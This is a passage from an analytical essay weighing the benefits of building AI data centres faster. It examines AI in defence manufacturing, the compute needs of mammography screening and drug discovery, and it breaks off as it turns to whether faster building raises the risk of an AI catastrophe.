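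After a part is cut, probes and cameras measure it, and an AI model trained on pictures of good and faulty parts can flag cracks or scratches. AI scheduling software assigns each machine its next job and reschedules the work when a machine breaks down. Other programs search purchase records for hidden weak points, such as two suppliers that both depend on the same small foundry. Designers use models to predict how a shape will bend or heat up, so they build fewer prototypes.

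Much of what companies call an AI factory is older automation. A robot arm that repeats the same weld, for example, needs no machine learning. Only the part of the gain that comes from AI can count in favour of AI.

Speeding up one step also shortens delivery time only if that step was holding up the rest. If a missile's rocket motor takes 24 months to make and its brackets take three, the missile would still take 24 months even if software cut the brackets to a week. The brackets might be cheaper, and the machinists could do other work.

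### Hadrian's machining plants

Hadrian, an American company founded in 2021, runs automated factories and sells their capacity to defence companies that don't want to build their own. Its software, Opus, handles scheduling, tool routing and inspection. The company says Opus cuts lead times from months to days (Dina, 2026, *Hadrian raises $1.37bn at a near-$8bn defence valuation*). Hadrian supplies Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril and has almost three million square feet at four sites. Investors valued it at $7.87 billion in August 2026, nearly five times its January valuation.

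Hadrian is a working business with demanding customers, which is some evidence that its methods are useful. But its valuation reflects investors' expectations, and the lead-time claim comes from the company itself. That claim is also about parts, which may then sit unused for months because of delays elsewhere in production.

The largest public commitment to Hadrian is a $900 million Navy contract to support three factories for submarine components. Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026) describes the first, which opened in Alabama in March. Hadrian wants to automate 80% of the work there, including welding, machining and inspection, and to train new workers in as little as 30 days. Its chief executive, Chris Power, talks of making the factory five to ten times more productive. He expected the plant to deliver materials within a year and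 reach full capacity in two, so all of these figures are still targets.

Other customers are at a similarly early stage, and their announcements describe output that the parties hope for. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in December that it would use Hadrian's machining and inspection system to make more parts for guided rockets and for the PAC-3 and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. In March 2026 the Army hired Hadrian to set up a plant at a Texas depot to make weapon components, including parts for small drones (U.S. Army, *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River*, 2026).

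The best argument for Hadrian's approach is the shortage of skilled labour. Power says that neither the Navy nor its main contractors can find enough trained people. Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who oversees submarine production, says a Virginia-class attack submarine with extra missile tubes takes about 18 million hours of work and a Columbia-class missile submarine takes 34 million. Building two Virginias and one Columbia each year therefore requires 70 million hours, and the yards are not keeping up. If software really lets a beginner do a machinist's work after a month, it would ease a shortage that money alone has not fixed. The Navy has put about $9.8 billion into submarine suppliers and their workforce since 2018, according to a Congressional Research Service figure cited by Defense One.

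Buyers might not pay less for weapons that are cheaper to make, because a high profit margin means that the manufacturer keeps much of the saving. David Ulevitch is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Hadrian. He told Hoffman, for *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind* (2026), that automated factories running at a high rate can produce "high-margin outcomes".

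### Anduril's Arsenal-1

Anduril makes weapons that can operate with little human control. People often cite its new Ohio factory, Arsenal-1, as an example of what technology companies can do for arms production. The factory's first product is the Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Reporters who toured the plant in March 2026 found workstations on a mostly empty floor, about 30 workers and almost no robots. The production head, John Malone, said, "We are definitely automation-free to start here" (*Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026).

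Anduril had planned it that way. Malone used to work at Tesla, and he told Breaking Defense in *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026) that an attempt to automate everything there nearly wrecked the launch of the Model 3. He wants people to build the first aircraft by hand and find out which steps are worth automating. Meanwhile, the company relies on a design that is easy to build. The airframe is aluminium instead of titanium, the engine comes from a business jet, and 94% of the components are commercially available. The designers also avoided castings and forgings, which few suppliers can make well.

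The results so far are modest and roughly on schedule. Each aircraft passes through 22 stations and spends five days at each when the factory runs one shift. At that pace, one should come off the line every five working days, or about 50 a year, which matches the company's initial goal. The company claims it could build 150 a year with three shifts. Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026) reports that the first Ohio-built Fury appeared on 27 July 2026, four months after work began. The plant had about 140 workers by then, and Anduril has committed to creating 4,008 jobs. WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026) puts the state's support at $310 million in grants, plus a tax credit that could be worth more than $450 million.

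A lack of orders may limit Arsenal-1's output more than production speed does. The Air Force has considered buying 100 to 150 aircraft in the first round and has given contracts to both Anduril and a competitor, General Atomics. At full capacity, Arsenal-1 could build all the first-round aircraft in a year.

Arsenal-1 may well prove to be a good factory, but for now it provides little evidence about AI in manufacturing, because the AI is in the aircraft. An advocate who counts the Fury as a benefit of AI has to defend it as a new kind of weapon.

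### Palantir's software for shipyards

Palantir, which Lonsdale co-founded, supplies the U.S. Navy with ShipOS, a system that combines records from shipyards and suppliers. The Navy says that in a pilot at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat, the software cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, reviews of materials that used to take weeks took less than an hour.

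These claims come from the Navy, which is the customer, so they are somewhat better evidence than the seller's marketing, though the Navy was also promoting its own programme. They are about planning time. If Electric Boat made such a schedule every week, the software would save about 8,300 hours a year. The simplest Virginia-class submarine takes 13 million hours to build, so the direct saving would be less than 0.1% of the work on one boat.

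The indirect saving could be much larger. Shipyard workers lose time when a valve arrives late or when two crews need the same compartment, and a planner who can redo the schedule in ten minutes can respond the same day. Delivery dates will be a better measure of this benefit than planning hours. In Breaking Defense's (2025) coverage of the launch, Mike Gallagher, who leads Palantir's defence work, acknowledged, "We have to prove the value." The first contract lasts two years and is meant to reach 100 suppliers, after which the Navy wants the companies to pay for the software. If they do, that will be better evidence of its value than the pilots.

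Better scheduling cannot fix some of the problems in shipyards. Portsmouth is one of four yards that maintain the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, and all four are in poor condition. *Rebuilding the Navy's Shipyards*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates that restoring them could take more than 50 years and cost more than $200 billion.

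### Why the Army is short of artillery shells

The clearest record of what limits arms production is for the 155 mm artillery shell. One factory forges and machines the shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive. A separate propellant charge fires it from the gun. The shell is much simpler than a missile, and the Army had money and political support for making more.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the U.S. Army set out to raise production of 155-millimeter artillery shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026 it was making 36,000 a month, according to the Pentagon's internal auditor (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition*, 2026). The Army had spent $4.5 billion on producing the shells between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver,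 2026, citing the audit). In July 2025, the Army said it was making 40,000 a month, the same as nearly a year earlier (Minadeo, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, 2025). Output then fell, unless the Army and the auditors count differently.

The auditors identified the steel bodies as the main limit. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) lists what each plant was supposed to make and what it made:

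| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly target | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The modern plant, in Mesquite, cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024. The Army advertised its high level of automation and digital data capture, but nearly two years later it had not produced any usable shell bodies. According to auditors quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026), the contractor, a division of General Dynamics, had bought equipment designed for an older shell and tried to adapt it to a longer, heavier one. Army officials knew this was risky but expected it to be quicker than ordering new machines. General Dynamics has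 since agreed to put in more of its own money, reportedly $200 million, and to replace equipment from its Turkish partner.

The failure shouldn't count against AI, since nothing in this account suggests that AI caused it. But the account does show that an automated, digitally monitored line is no use if the forging equipment doesn't suit the part. Similarly, Scranton fell short because it had trouble upgrading its machinery.

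Explosives and propellants also constrain production. The four plants' output adds up to about 46,000 bodies, but the Army finished only 36,000 shells. Some bodies may have been waiting for explosive, or the two figures may cover slightly different things. In October 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) quoted an official saying that propelling charges had become the limiting factor in reaching 100,000. These charges need high-grade nitrocellulose, which the United States was importing. At the opening of the Mesquite plant, Roaten reported in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* that explosives and propellants had also been slow to start up despite the funding.

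A complete shell needs every component, so the scarcest one limits output. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. If Mesquite still makes nothing by then and the other three plants reach their targets, they will make only 71,000 shell bodies a month, and doubling the filling capacity again would not increase output. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) makes the same point about current production.

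Guided missiles have further bottlenecks. Most need solid-fuel rocket motors, which only a few American companies make. Workers pour the propellant into the casing as a thick paste, which then takes days to set. AI may help engineers find a propellant recipe that sets faster or spot a flawed motor on an X-ray, but a new explosives plant still needs land, permits, specialised machinery and people who know how to run it safely.

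Factories also need customers who will still be buying in ten years, because a company that builds a plant during a war may have no orders after it. The Army now plans on only 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite, with foreign buyers as the plant's main market. Power makes a reasonable case that automation would help, since a factory of general-purpose machines can stand partly idle and switch products when an urgent order arrives, without hiring and dismissing hundreds of people. But someone would have to pay for the idle machines, which is a decision for Congress.

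On this evidence, AI has probably made some parts cheaper and some planning faster, but almost no additional finished weapons can be traced to it. That could change by 2028, when Hadrian's Alabama plant should be at full capacity and the Navy will know whether shipbuilders want to keep ShipOS.

### Making weapons and choosing targets

Supporters and critics of military AI tend to treat production and targeting as one subject. Lonsdale's interview with Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has a segment called "The factory is the weapon" followed by one called "Magical AI weapons". The New Republic cites the bombing of the Iranian school as a reason not to build data centres, and adds that Palantir's contracts for the targeting system have been worth up to $1.4 billion since 2024.

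Production software affects how many missiles a country has, while targeting software affects what it hits with them, and a country could use either without the other. If Palantir's system helped to kill schoolgirls, that isn't evidence against a program that schedules welders, and a quick strike on 500 targets doesn't show that AI can increase shell production.

An army that can pick targets faster can use up its ammunition faster, so AI in targeting may create part of the shortage that AI in factories is supposed to relieve. Anyone who credits AI with easing the shortage should also count whatever it adds to it.

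### The case for more weapons

American munitions stocks are low. Shipments to Ukraine, foreign sales and training have used up more than 3.6 million 155 mm shells since 2022. Even if no more were used, replacing them would take more than eight years at the March 2026 production rate, or three years at the target rate. The war with Iran has drawn down other munitions, which Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026) gives as a reason for the urgency around Arsenal-1.

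Sankar, who sells software to the armed forces, claims that the United States used ten years of weapons production in ten weeks of fighting, according to the summary of Lonsdale's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar on Heretics, AI Weapons, and Rebuilding the Arsenal*. The summary does not specify which weapons he means. If the figure is right for some weapons, the military used those weapons 52 times as fast as factories made them. Even a tenfold rise in output, the top of Hadrian's range, would replace them at only about a fifth of the rate they were used. A country therefore fights a short war with the weapons it has already stored, and faster production is most valuable in the years before the war.

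Full weapons stockpiles could also deter an attack, and preventing a war would save lives on all sides. A government that is thinking of attacking its neighbour considers what it would lose and whether it would succeed. The attack looks more attractive if it believes the defenders would run out of interceptors in the third week. The U.S. Army's *US Army and industry partners mobilize to boost US artillery production* cites "credible deterrence" in explaining the target of 100,000 shells. The inspector general warned that the shortfall could leave the United States and its allies unable to meet their needs in a future conflict.

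It is hard to measure how much a given stockpile deters attack. When no attack comes, the rival may have been deterred, or may never have meant to attack. The benefit also depends on what the rival knows and believes, so the ten-thousandth missile might add a great deal or nothing. Deterrence is still real, since a country that nobody can defend is an easier target. Ukraine's need for shells was also clear once Russia had invaded.

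### Arms races, civilian deaths and who uses the weapons

Opponents can also cite the depleted munitions stocks. The United States used up some of them in a war with Iran that The New Republic calls one of aggression. The magazine also points to the government's seizure of a foreign head of state and its threats to annex Greenland, and argues that fear of China should not distract from what Washington is already doing. On that view, the shortage is partly a restraint, and refilling the stocks makes the next war easier to start. But a shortage restrains defensive wars just as much, so the strength of the argument depends on which kind of war the reader expects the country to fight.

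More munitions also kill more civilians if governments use them, even in a justified war. Artillery shells spread fragments over a wide area, and some that fail to explode kill people years later. A larger supply could shorten a war by letting one side win, or prolong it by letting both sides keep firing.

Then there are the rivals. When one country builds more missiles for its own protection, its neighbour can't be sure of the purpose and may build more as well. Both end up poorer and no safer, and each takes the other's missiles as proof of bad intentions. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is not a law of nature. A rival may lack the money or factories to respond, or may already be building as fast as it can, in which case American restraint would gain nothing. Faster production methods also spread, since other countries can buy milling machines and write scheduling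 software too. (Competition with China over AI itself raises a similar problem with different stakes.)

### Relative and absolute gains

Finding tumours early is an absolute gain. When software helps a radiologist in Sweden find a dangerous tumour early, the patient benefits and nobody in Norway is worse off. If Norway adopts the same software, its patients benefit too. Military strength is relative, because the value of a country's missiles depends on how they compare with a possible enemy's.

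A deliberately crude model shows the difference. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of all the missiles, so each has a 50% chance. If one builds another 500, its share rises to 1,500 out of 2,500, or 60%, and the other's falls to 40%. If the second also builds 500, both return to 50%, but together they have paid for 1,000 more missiles, and a war could now be more destructive.

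The weapons can still be valuable, because it may matter enormously which side wins, and most people would not treat an invader's loss as cancelling the defender's gain. Their value to the world depends on whether the extra strength makes wars less likely, how many people die in the wars that do happen, who wins, and what else the money could have bought. Each of these can be positive or negative.

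Larger weapons stocks could prevent or cause many deaths. As an invented example, a 1% chance each year of a war that would kill a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. If larger stocks lowered the chance to 0.9%, they would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year, about as many as the most optimistic estimate for AI in American breast screening. If a rival's response raised the chance to 1.1%, the stocks would add 1,000 instead. Informed people disagree about whether larger stocks would save lives on balance, whereas the main uncertainty about screening is how large its benefit is. Much of any harm from weapons would fall on foreigners who had no say.

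The benefit of producing more weapons depends on which weapons they are, who holds them, and how rivals are likely to respond. An advocate has to specify these things, and can't simply add shells or missiles to cancers detected to get the total benefit of AI. The case is easiest to make for interceptors, because a PAC-3 interceptor that destroys a missile above a city saves the people below, much as a doctor would. Cheap interceptors would be especially useful, since an attacker can now exhaust a defence by firing missiles or drones that cost less than the interceptors. But rivals may respond with more missiles, and a government that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to attack.

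## How much of these benefits depends on new data centres

Premise 2 is that building data centres faster brings more of the benefits of AI, or brings them sooner. Testing it means finding out how much computing the benefits use, who gets the new capacity, and whether something other than computing is limiting the benefits. A hospital that already has enough computing power to read its mammograms, for example, gains nothing from additional data centres.

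### Total and marginal benefit

The total benefit of AI in breast screening is what patients and hospitals would lose without the software. The marginal benefit of building data centres faster is only what the extra speed adds, so a screening program that would find the same cancers at either pace doesn't count towards it.

Many of the benefits would arrive eventually at either pace, so building faster only brings them forward. The added benefit is roughly the yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years gained. A program that will prevent 1,000 deaths a year prevents 500 more if it arrives six months sooner, and about three more if it arrives a day sooner.

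### The computing behind a year of mammograms

American clinics perform roughly 40 million mammograms a year. If software takes ten seconds on one chip to process each mammogram, all of them take 400 million chip-seconds. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so 13 chips running all year could do the work.

Using sourced figures changes this estimate only a little. The FDA's *MQSA National Statistics* list 43,052,991 mammography procedures a year as of March 2025, excluding those at veterans' hospitals. In *VAI-B* (2023), Cossío, Schurz and colleagues ran three commercial programs on Swedish mammograms in Amazon's cloud, and each took 10 to 15 seconds per examination. At 15 seconds, the United States would need about 646 million chip-seconds a year, or about 20 chips running continuously.

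The chips' power use can be estimated from OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including the equipment around it. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has now overtaken Colossus 2 as the largest, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch warns that such estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4.

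| Assumptions | Chips running all year | Power | Share of the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million scans, 10 seconds each | 13 | 14 kW | 0.001% |
| 43 million scans, 15 seconds each | 20 | 22 kW | 0.002% |
| The same, with 1,000 times the compute | 20,500 | 22 MW | 2% |

Twenty-two kilowatts would run about ten electric kettles. The last row allows for more computing per scan. The Swedish images were two-dimensional, but 8,266 of the 8,963 certified American facilities have machines that take three-dimensional mammograms. These produce several dozen images for each view, which might multiply the work by 50. The other factor of 20 allows for larger models and for comparisons with a woman's earlier scans. Clinics scan during working hours, and if the software had to process every scan within those 2,000 hours a year instead of running through the night, the last row would rise to about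 9% of the site.

Even the figure in the middle row seems too high, judging by the hardware hospitals use. ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara* (2024) lists a minimum of eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer has, and a hospital can run the program on its own server. According to Health Imaging's *AI loaded onto mammography systems can flag possible cancers in real time*, another company, MedCognetics, has built its cancer-detection software into the mammography machine, so it needs no cloud connection or separate workstation.

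The evidence on energy supports the same conclusion, but there is little of it. *Potential reduction in healthcare carbon footprint by autonomous artificial intelligence* estimates that a program that checks eyes for diabetic damage uses 0.03 to 0.3 watt-hours per examination, compared with 4.5 in the middle row of the table. But *Evaluating the environmental sustainability of AI in radiology*, a systematic review, found only six studies that had measured energy use or emissions, and all six were of algorithms designed to be efficient.

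Training medical screening models adds little to the demand for data centres. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a model trained on two chips for 15 days and then on four cheaper ones for 27 days, a total of 3,312 chip-hours. A site with New Carlisle's power and chips like OpenAI's could supply that many chip-hours in about 13 seconds. A thousand such training runs would take about three and a half hours.

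### A rougher estimate for factories

Arms makers rarely publish how much computing their software uses, so any figure for factories is partly guesswork. The Navy says Palantir's ShipOS produces a submarine builder's schedule in under ten minutes. If each schedule used 100 chips for the full ten minutes, and 100 companies ran one every week, the combined work would equal about ten chips running all year.

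Inspection cameras, tool-path software and machine monitoring would add to this, though some of these systems run on small computers beside the machine. *Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026), for example, presents a monitoring model for nuclear plants, where instruments have too little power to run a model that needs much energy. If 1,000 factories each used 20 data-centre chips, which is a deliberately high guess, the chips would draw 22 megawatts. That is 2% of one large site's power, the same as the highest mammography estimate. Simulating new designs could take considerably more, and so could a firm that used thousands of AI agents as engineers.

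### Where the new capacity goes

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and uses such as video generation, robotics, biology and social media recommendations. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than everyone else. If their combined compute kept growing a third faster than the world's, their share would rise from about 20% to about 80% within five years.

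Frontier developers divide their compute among research (mostly experiments), training models for release, and inference. Published figures usually combine research and training.

| Company and period | Research and training | Inference for customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
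| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion (66%) | at most $2.4 billion (27%) |

Epoch AI based the figures for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 on press reports. The latest figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which calculated them from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares. In these latest figures, research and training includes Anthropic's own use of its models, and free public access may account for the remaining 7%. Only a minority of research and training spending goes to the runs that produce released models, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which drew on filings by two Chinese developers.

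If Anthropic kept these proportions, about two-thirds of any new capacity would go to developing new models or to its own work. Medical scans and weapons factories would use a small part of the rest. So the benefit of adding capacity depends mainly on what the next models can do that the present ones can't.

### General-purpose models

Supporters of the buildout can object that the number of chips behind today's mammography software is a poor guide to how much future benefits will depend on new data centres. City Journal compares computing capacity to electricity, whose value nobody could have judged by counting the light bulbs of 1900. A general-purpose model might one day read a mammogram, compare it with the woman's history, write the report and arrange the follow-up. In a factory, a similar model might design a bracket, program the milling machine and contact a supplier about a late delivery.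 Hospitals and manufacturers would then depend on frontier models, which only very large data centres can train.

Running a general-purpose model for a medical task can take little computing. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a small OpenAI language model that anyone can download checked for signs of self-harm in the notes that staff write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The model read every note three times, then examined the suspicious ones, about 6%, in five more detailed passes. One chip could process an Australian hospital's 260 to 300 daily notes in about two minutes, so two chips could handle a thousand such hospitals.

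The objection has force when applied to training. If the next frontier model could do something valuable for patients that smaller models can't, faster building might bring it sooner. Some evidence suggests that general models are becoming ordinary scientific tools. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But a biologist who acknowledges a language model may have used it to analyse data or only to tidy up the English. A better test would be to give a frontier model and a program like Transpara the same mammograms and see which misses fewer cancers.

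This is probably the best argument for premise 2, but it changes the supporter's claim. Medical scans originally appealed as an example because their benefits were concrete, while the catastrophe was speculative. The medical benefits of future frontier models are also speculative, and they depend on the same growth in general ability that worries people like Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone who counts forecast benefits can't reject the dangers merely because they are forecasts.

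### Cheaper chips and cheaper power

Data centres could also help hospitals and factories through early purchases that help make new technologies cheap for everyone. Not Boring gives the integrated circuit as a precedent. In 1961 the American company Fairchild was selling the chips for $120 each, and few buyers had a good reason to pay that much. But the computer for the Apollo Moon missions needed them, and by 1963 it was taking 60% of American production. Fairchild cut its prices as volume grew, eventually to a dollar or two, and ordinary computer makers began to buy. On this account, data centres are now providing the same early demand for geothermal power, new kinds of electrical transformer and advanced reactors.

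The precedent applies better to reactors than to AI chips. In 1963, almost all integrated circuits went to military and space programmes, whereas AI chips already have a huge commercial market. Demand has been driving prices up in 2026, and according to You, the hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen about 30% so far. Over a longer period, though, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and mass production has presumably contributed to that.

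Cheaper chips would hardly affect the price of a mammogram, though. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and part of another. That works out to at most $5.70 per chip-hour, or 2.4 cents for 15 seconds of computing. Linköping's hospital pays €1.90 per examination for its AI licence, so even if computing were free and the seller passed on the whole saving, the software would cost only about 1% less.

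New electricity infrastructure is more likely to have lasting benefits outside AI. Gradient Flow's *The AI Data Center Backlash Has a Blind Spot* argues that power plants and transmission lines will stay useful long after the chips are obsolete. If demand for AI disappoints, factories and growing cities can use the power instead. An arms plant in the 2030s might well benefit. But this depends on data centres paying for the grid they need, as Gradient Flow recommends. The article also acknowledges that the rush for electricity could keep coal and gas plants running longer.

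### Chatbots that pay for science

Few people would build a gigawatt site for mammography or protein research alone, so commercial customers have to pay for most of the capacity that scientists use. Anthropic, for example, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on computing for its commercial customers. Much of its revenue growth came from businesses using its models to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Without that revenue, the company could hardly afford to train models that biologists also find useful.

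Computing capacity is also scarce. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply. Supporters of faster construction can fairly conclude that building more slowly leaves some people without the computing they want.

In a shortage, however, prices rise until the buyers for whom computing was barely worth the price stop buying. Screening is worth much more than the computing it uses. Linköping saves €1.91 of radiologists' time on each woman, so it would still pay a few cents for the computing if the price of chips tripled. Extra capacity therefore mostly goes to uses that were not quite worth paying for before. University scientists on fixed grants are an exception, since their work may be valuable even though they can't outbid a software company. A government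 that wanted to help them could reserve some existing capacity for research.

### Drug discovery

The largest medical gains from AI may come from new drugs, because a cure for a common cancer would save more lives than any improvement in reading scans. Moderna's melanoma vaccine and Anthropic's protein designs, which City Journal cites, are early signs of these gains.

More computing might shorten the search for a promising molecule, but the search is only part of the work. If a drug takes twelve years to reach patients and the search takes two of them, halving the search brings the drug forward by one year. Researchers still have to test the drug on patients and wait to see whether they recover, relapse or suffer side effects. A protein that binds to its target, as some of Anthropic's designs did, may still be toxic or make no difference to the disease.

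The larger benefit would come from drug candidates that fail less often. If one drug in ten now succeeds in human trials, and better models raised this to two in ten, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. It is uncertain whether this will happen, and whether it would take a larger frontier model or just more laboratory data. It is still the most important possible benefit, because the yearly gain could be so large that getting it even a few weeks sooner would matter.

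### What else delays the benefits

Screening programmes want evidence that software is safe before they rely on it, and that evidence takes time to gather. When NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (2021) reviewed five products for the British health service, none had the evidence that the country's screening committee required. The committee wanted results from ordinary screening populations, comparisons between products, and counts of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The Swedish MASAI trial has since supplied some of this for one of the products, but it enrolled its last women in December 2022 and reported interval cancers only in 2026. The researchers had to wait for cancers to appear, and more chips would not have shortened the wait. NICE also noted that developers update their software so often that the evidence is usually out of date by the time it is published.

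Payment and installation cause further delay. According to Hill and Roadevin's British figures, computer systems, governance and staff time cost almost twice as much per examination as the AI licence. A 2019 official review cited by NICE found broad agreement that the computer systems for breast screening urgently needed replacing. Learning the software is easier, since Transpara's makers train staff in less than two hours.

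Patient records are harder to obtain than computing power. Before Cossío and colleagues could test the three programs, they needed approval from an ethics authority, the legal owner of the data at each radiology department and the national cancer registry. They also had to remove patients' identities from the images and prevent the software companies from accessing them. Data centres did help, because most hospitals lack the equipment to run such tests, but an ordinary commercial cloud was enough. The researchers found renting servers quicker than building their own. The servers were in Germany, which the researchers thought might cause legal trouble for hospitals outside Europe. That is a reason for a country to have some data-centre capacity of its own, though mammograms would need only a few racks of servers.

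Delays in weapons production are more physical. The Army is short of artillery shells mainly because plants can't make enough steel shell bodies, and more computing would not repair the plants' machinery.

### Competition for equipment and workers

Data centres may even set hospitals and arms plants back by buying things that they also need, most clearly memory chips. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes a global shortage in late 2026, caused by the growth of data centres, with some prices rising tenfold in a year. It will probably last at least until new factories open in 2028. Uko (2026), in *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*, reported a warning that the shortage could raise prices in the medical, car and telecommunications industries.

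Higher memory prices add very little to the cost of mammography software. If memory rose from $5 to $50 a gigabyte, the 24 gigabytes that Transpara needs would cost $1,200 instead of $120. A hospital that processed 10,000 examinations a year for five years would pay about two cents more for each, though that is almost as much as it would save if the chip time were free. Makers of scanners and other medical machines, which also contain memory, may have more trouble getting enough of it than paying for it, because AI companies buy years ahead. SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, has sold its main types of memory through 2029.

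Transformers are a more serious problem for arms production. A new explosives plant needs a grid connection, as a data centre does, and transformers are so scarce that data centres themselves are running late. Not Boring welcomes developers' willingness to pay almost anything for equipment that arrives quickly, but other buyers then have to match their price or wait. American law lets the government put defence orders first, which protects arms plants better than it protects hospitals. Most plants and hospitals buy their electricity instead of generating it, so they face higher bills or a longer wait for a connection when data centres take the available gas turbines.

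Competition for labour is harder to judge. According to Gradient Flow, building one site can employ more than a thousand people for several years, many of them electricians. Shipyards are also short of skilled workers. A construction electrician can't simply switch to building submarines, but young people choosing a trade can go where the pay is better.

These shortages should ease in time, because high prices encourage manufacturers to expand. The memory industry has a long history of shortages followed by gluts, and hospitals could benefit from the next glut. Until then, a policy that speeds up demand for data centres but not the supply of equipment will mostly raise prices.

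### What a year's faster building would bring forward

If acceleration worked extremely well, the world could have next year's computing capacity this year. That would be a large increase, since the AI chips sold each quarter now provide about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, according to Epoch.

Building data centres faster would hardly change breast screening. If a lack of computing caused 1% of the delay in adopting AI, building them a year sooner would bring adoption forward by less than four days. The highest estimate for the United States is that AI would prevent about 1,100 deaths a year, so adopting it that much sooner would prevent about 11 deaths in total. If computing caused 10% of the delay, which seems far too high for software that runs on a desktop computer, adoption would come about five weeks sooner and prevent about 110 deaths. At the lowest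 estimate, AI prevents no deaths, so adopting it sooner would not save any lives. Tuberculosis screening has a larger possible benefit, but it depends even more on machines, staff and drugs.

Building data centres faster might get planning software to some munitions suppliers a few days or weeks sooner. But shell production would not rise until the plants could make more steel bodies, and it could fall slightly if a data centre got a transformer that an explosives plant was waiting for. The supply of rocket motors limits interceptor production in the same way.

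New drugs could change the answer. As an invented example, if AI eventually led to medicines that prevented 100,000 deaths a year, and a year of faster data centre building brought them forward by one month, that would prevent about 8,300 deaths. The true figure could be several times higher, or zero if trials and laboratory work determine how soon the medicines arrive.

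## Whether building faster raises the chance of a catastrophe

The largest benefit that faster building might bring is new drugs, but developing them may depend on the same frontier models that some people fear could cause a catastrophe. For the argument to succeed, premise 3, that faster building adds little catastrophic risk, must be true of the general-purpose systems that most of the new capacity will serve.

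### Why a person's total estimate doesn't settle the question

Marginal risk is how much building faster changes the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might put that chance at 90% at either pace, because they think the problem needs decades of work and a few months make no difference. Someone less worried might put it at 2.3% with faster building and 2.0% without, because they think governments can manage the danger if they have time. The less worried person has the stronger objection to building faster, because they think it adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk.

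Nobody appears to have asked experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe both with and without faster building. The added risk therefore has to be estimated from how many months sooner the extra compute would bring dangerous capabilities and how much risk each of those months adds. It is roughly the product of the two, so it is small if either is small, and negative if getting those capabilities sooner makes the world safer.

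### From more chips to earlier capabilities

Developers can use extra compute to train larger models, run more experiments, or run more AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and the difficulty of the tasks models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. Better algorithms and data explain part of the increase in task difficulty, but few people in the field doubt that compute explains much of it.

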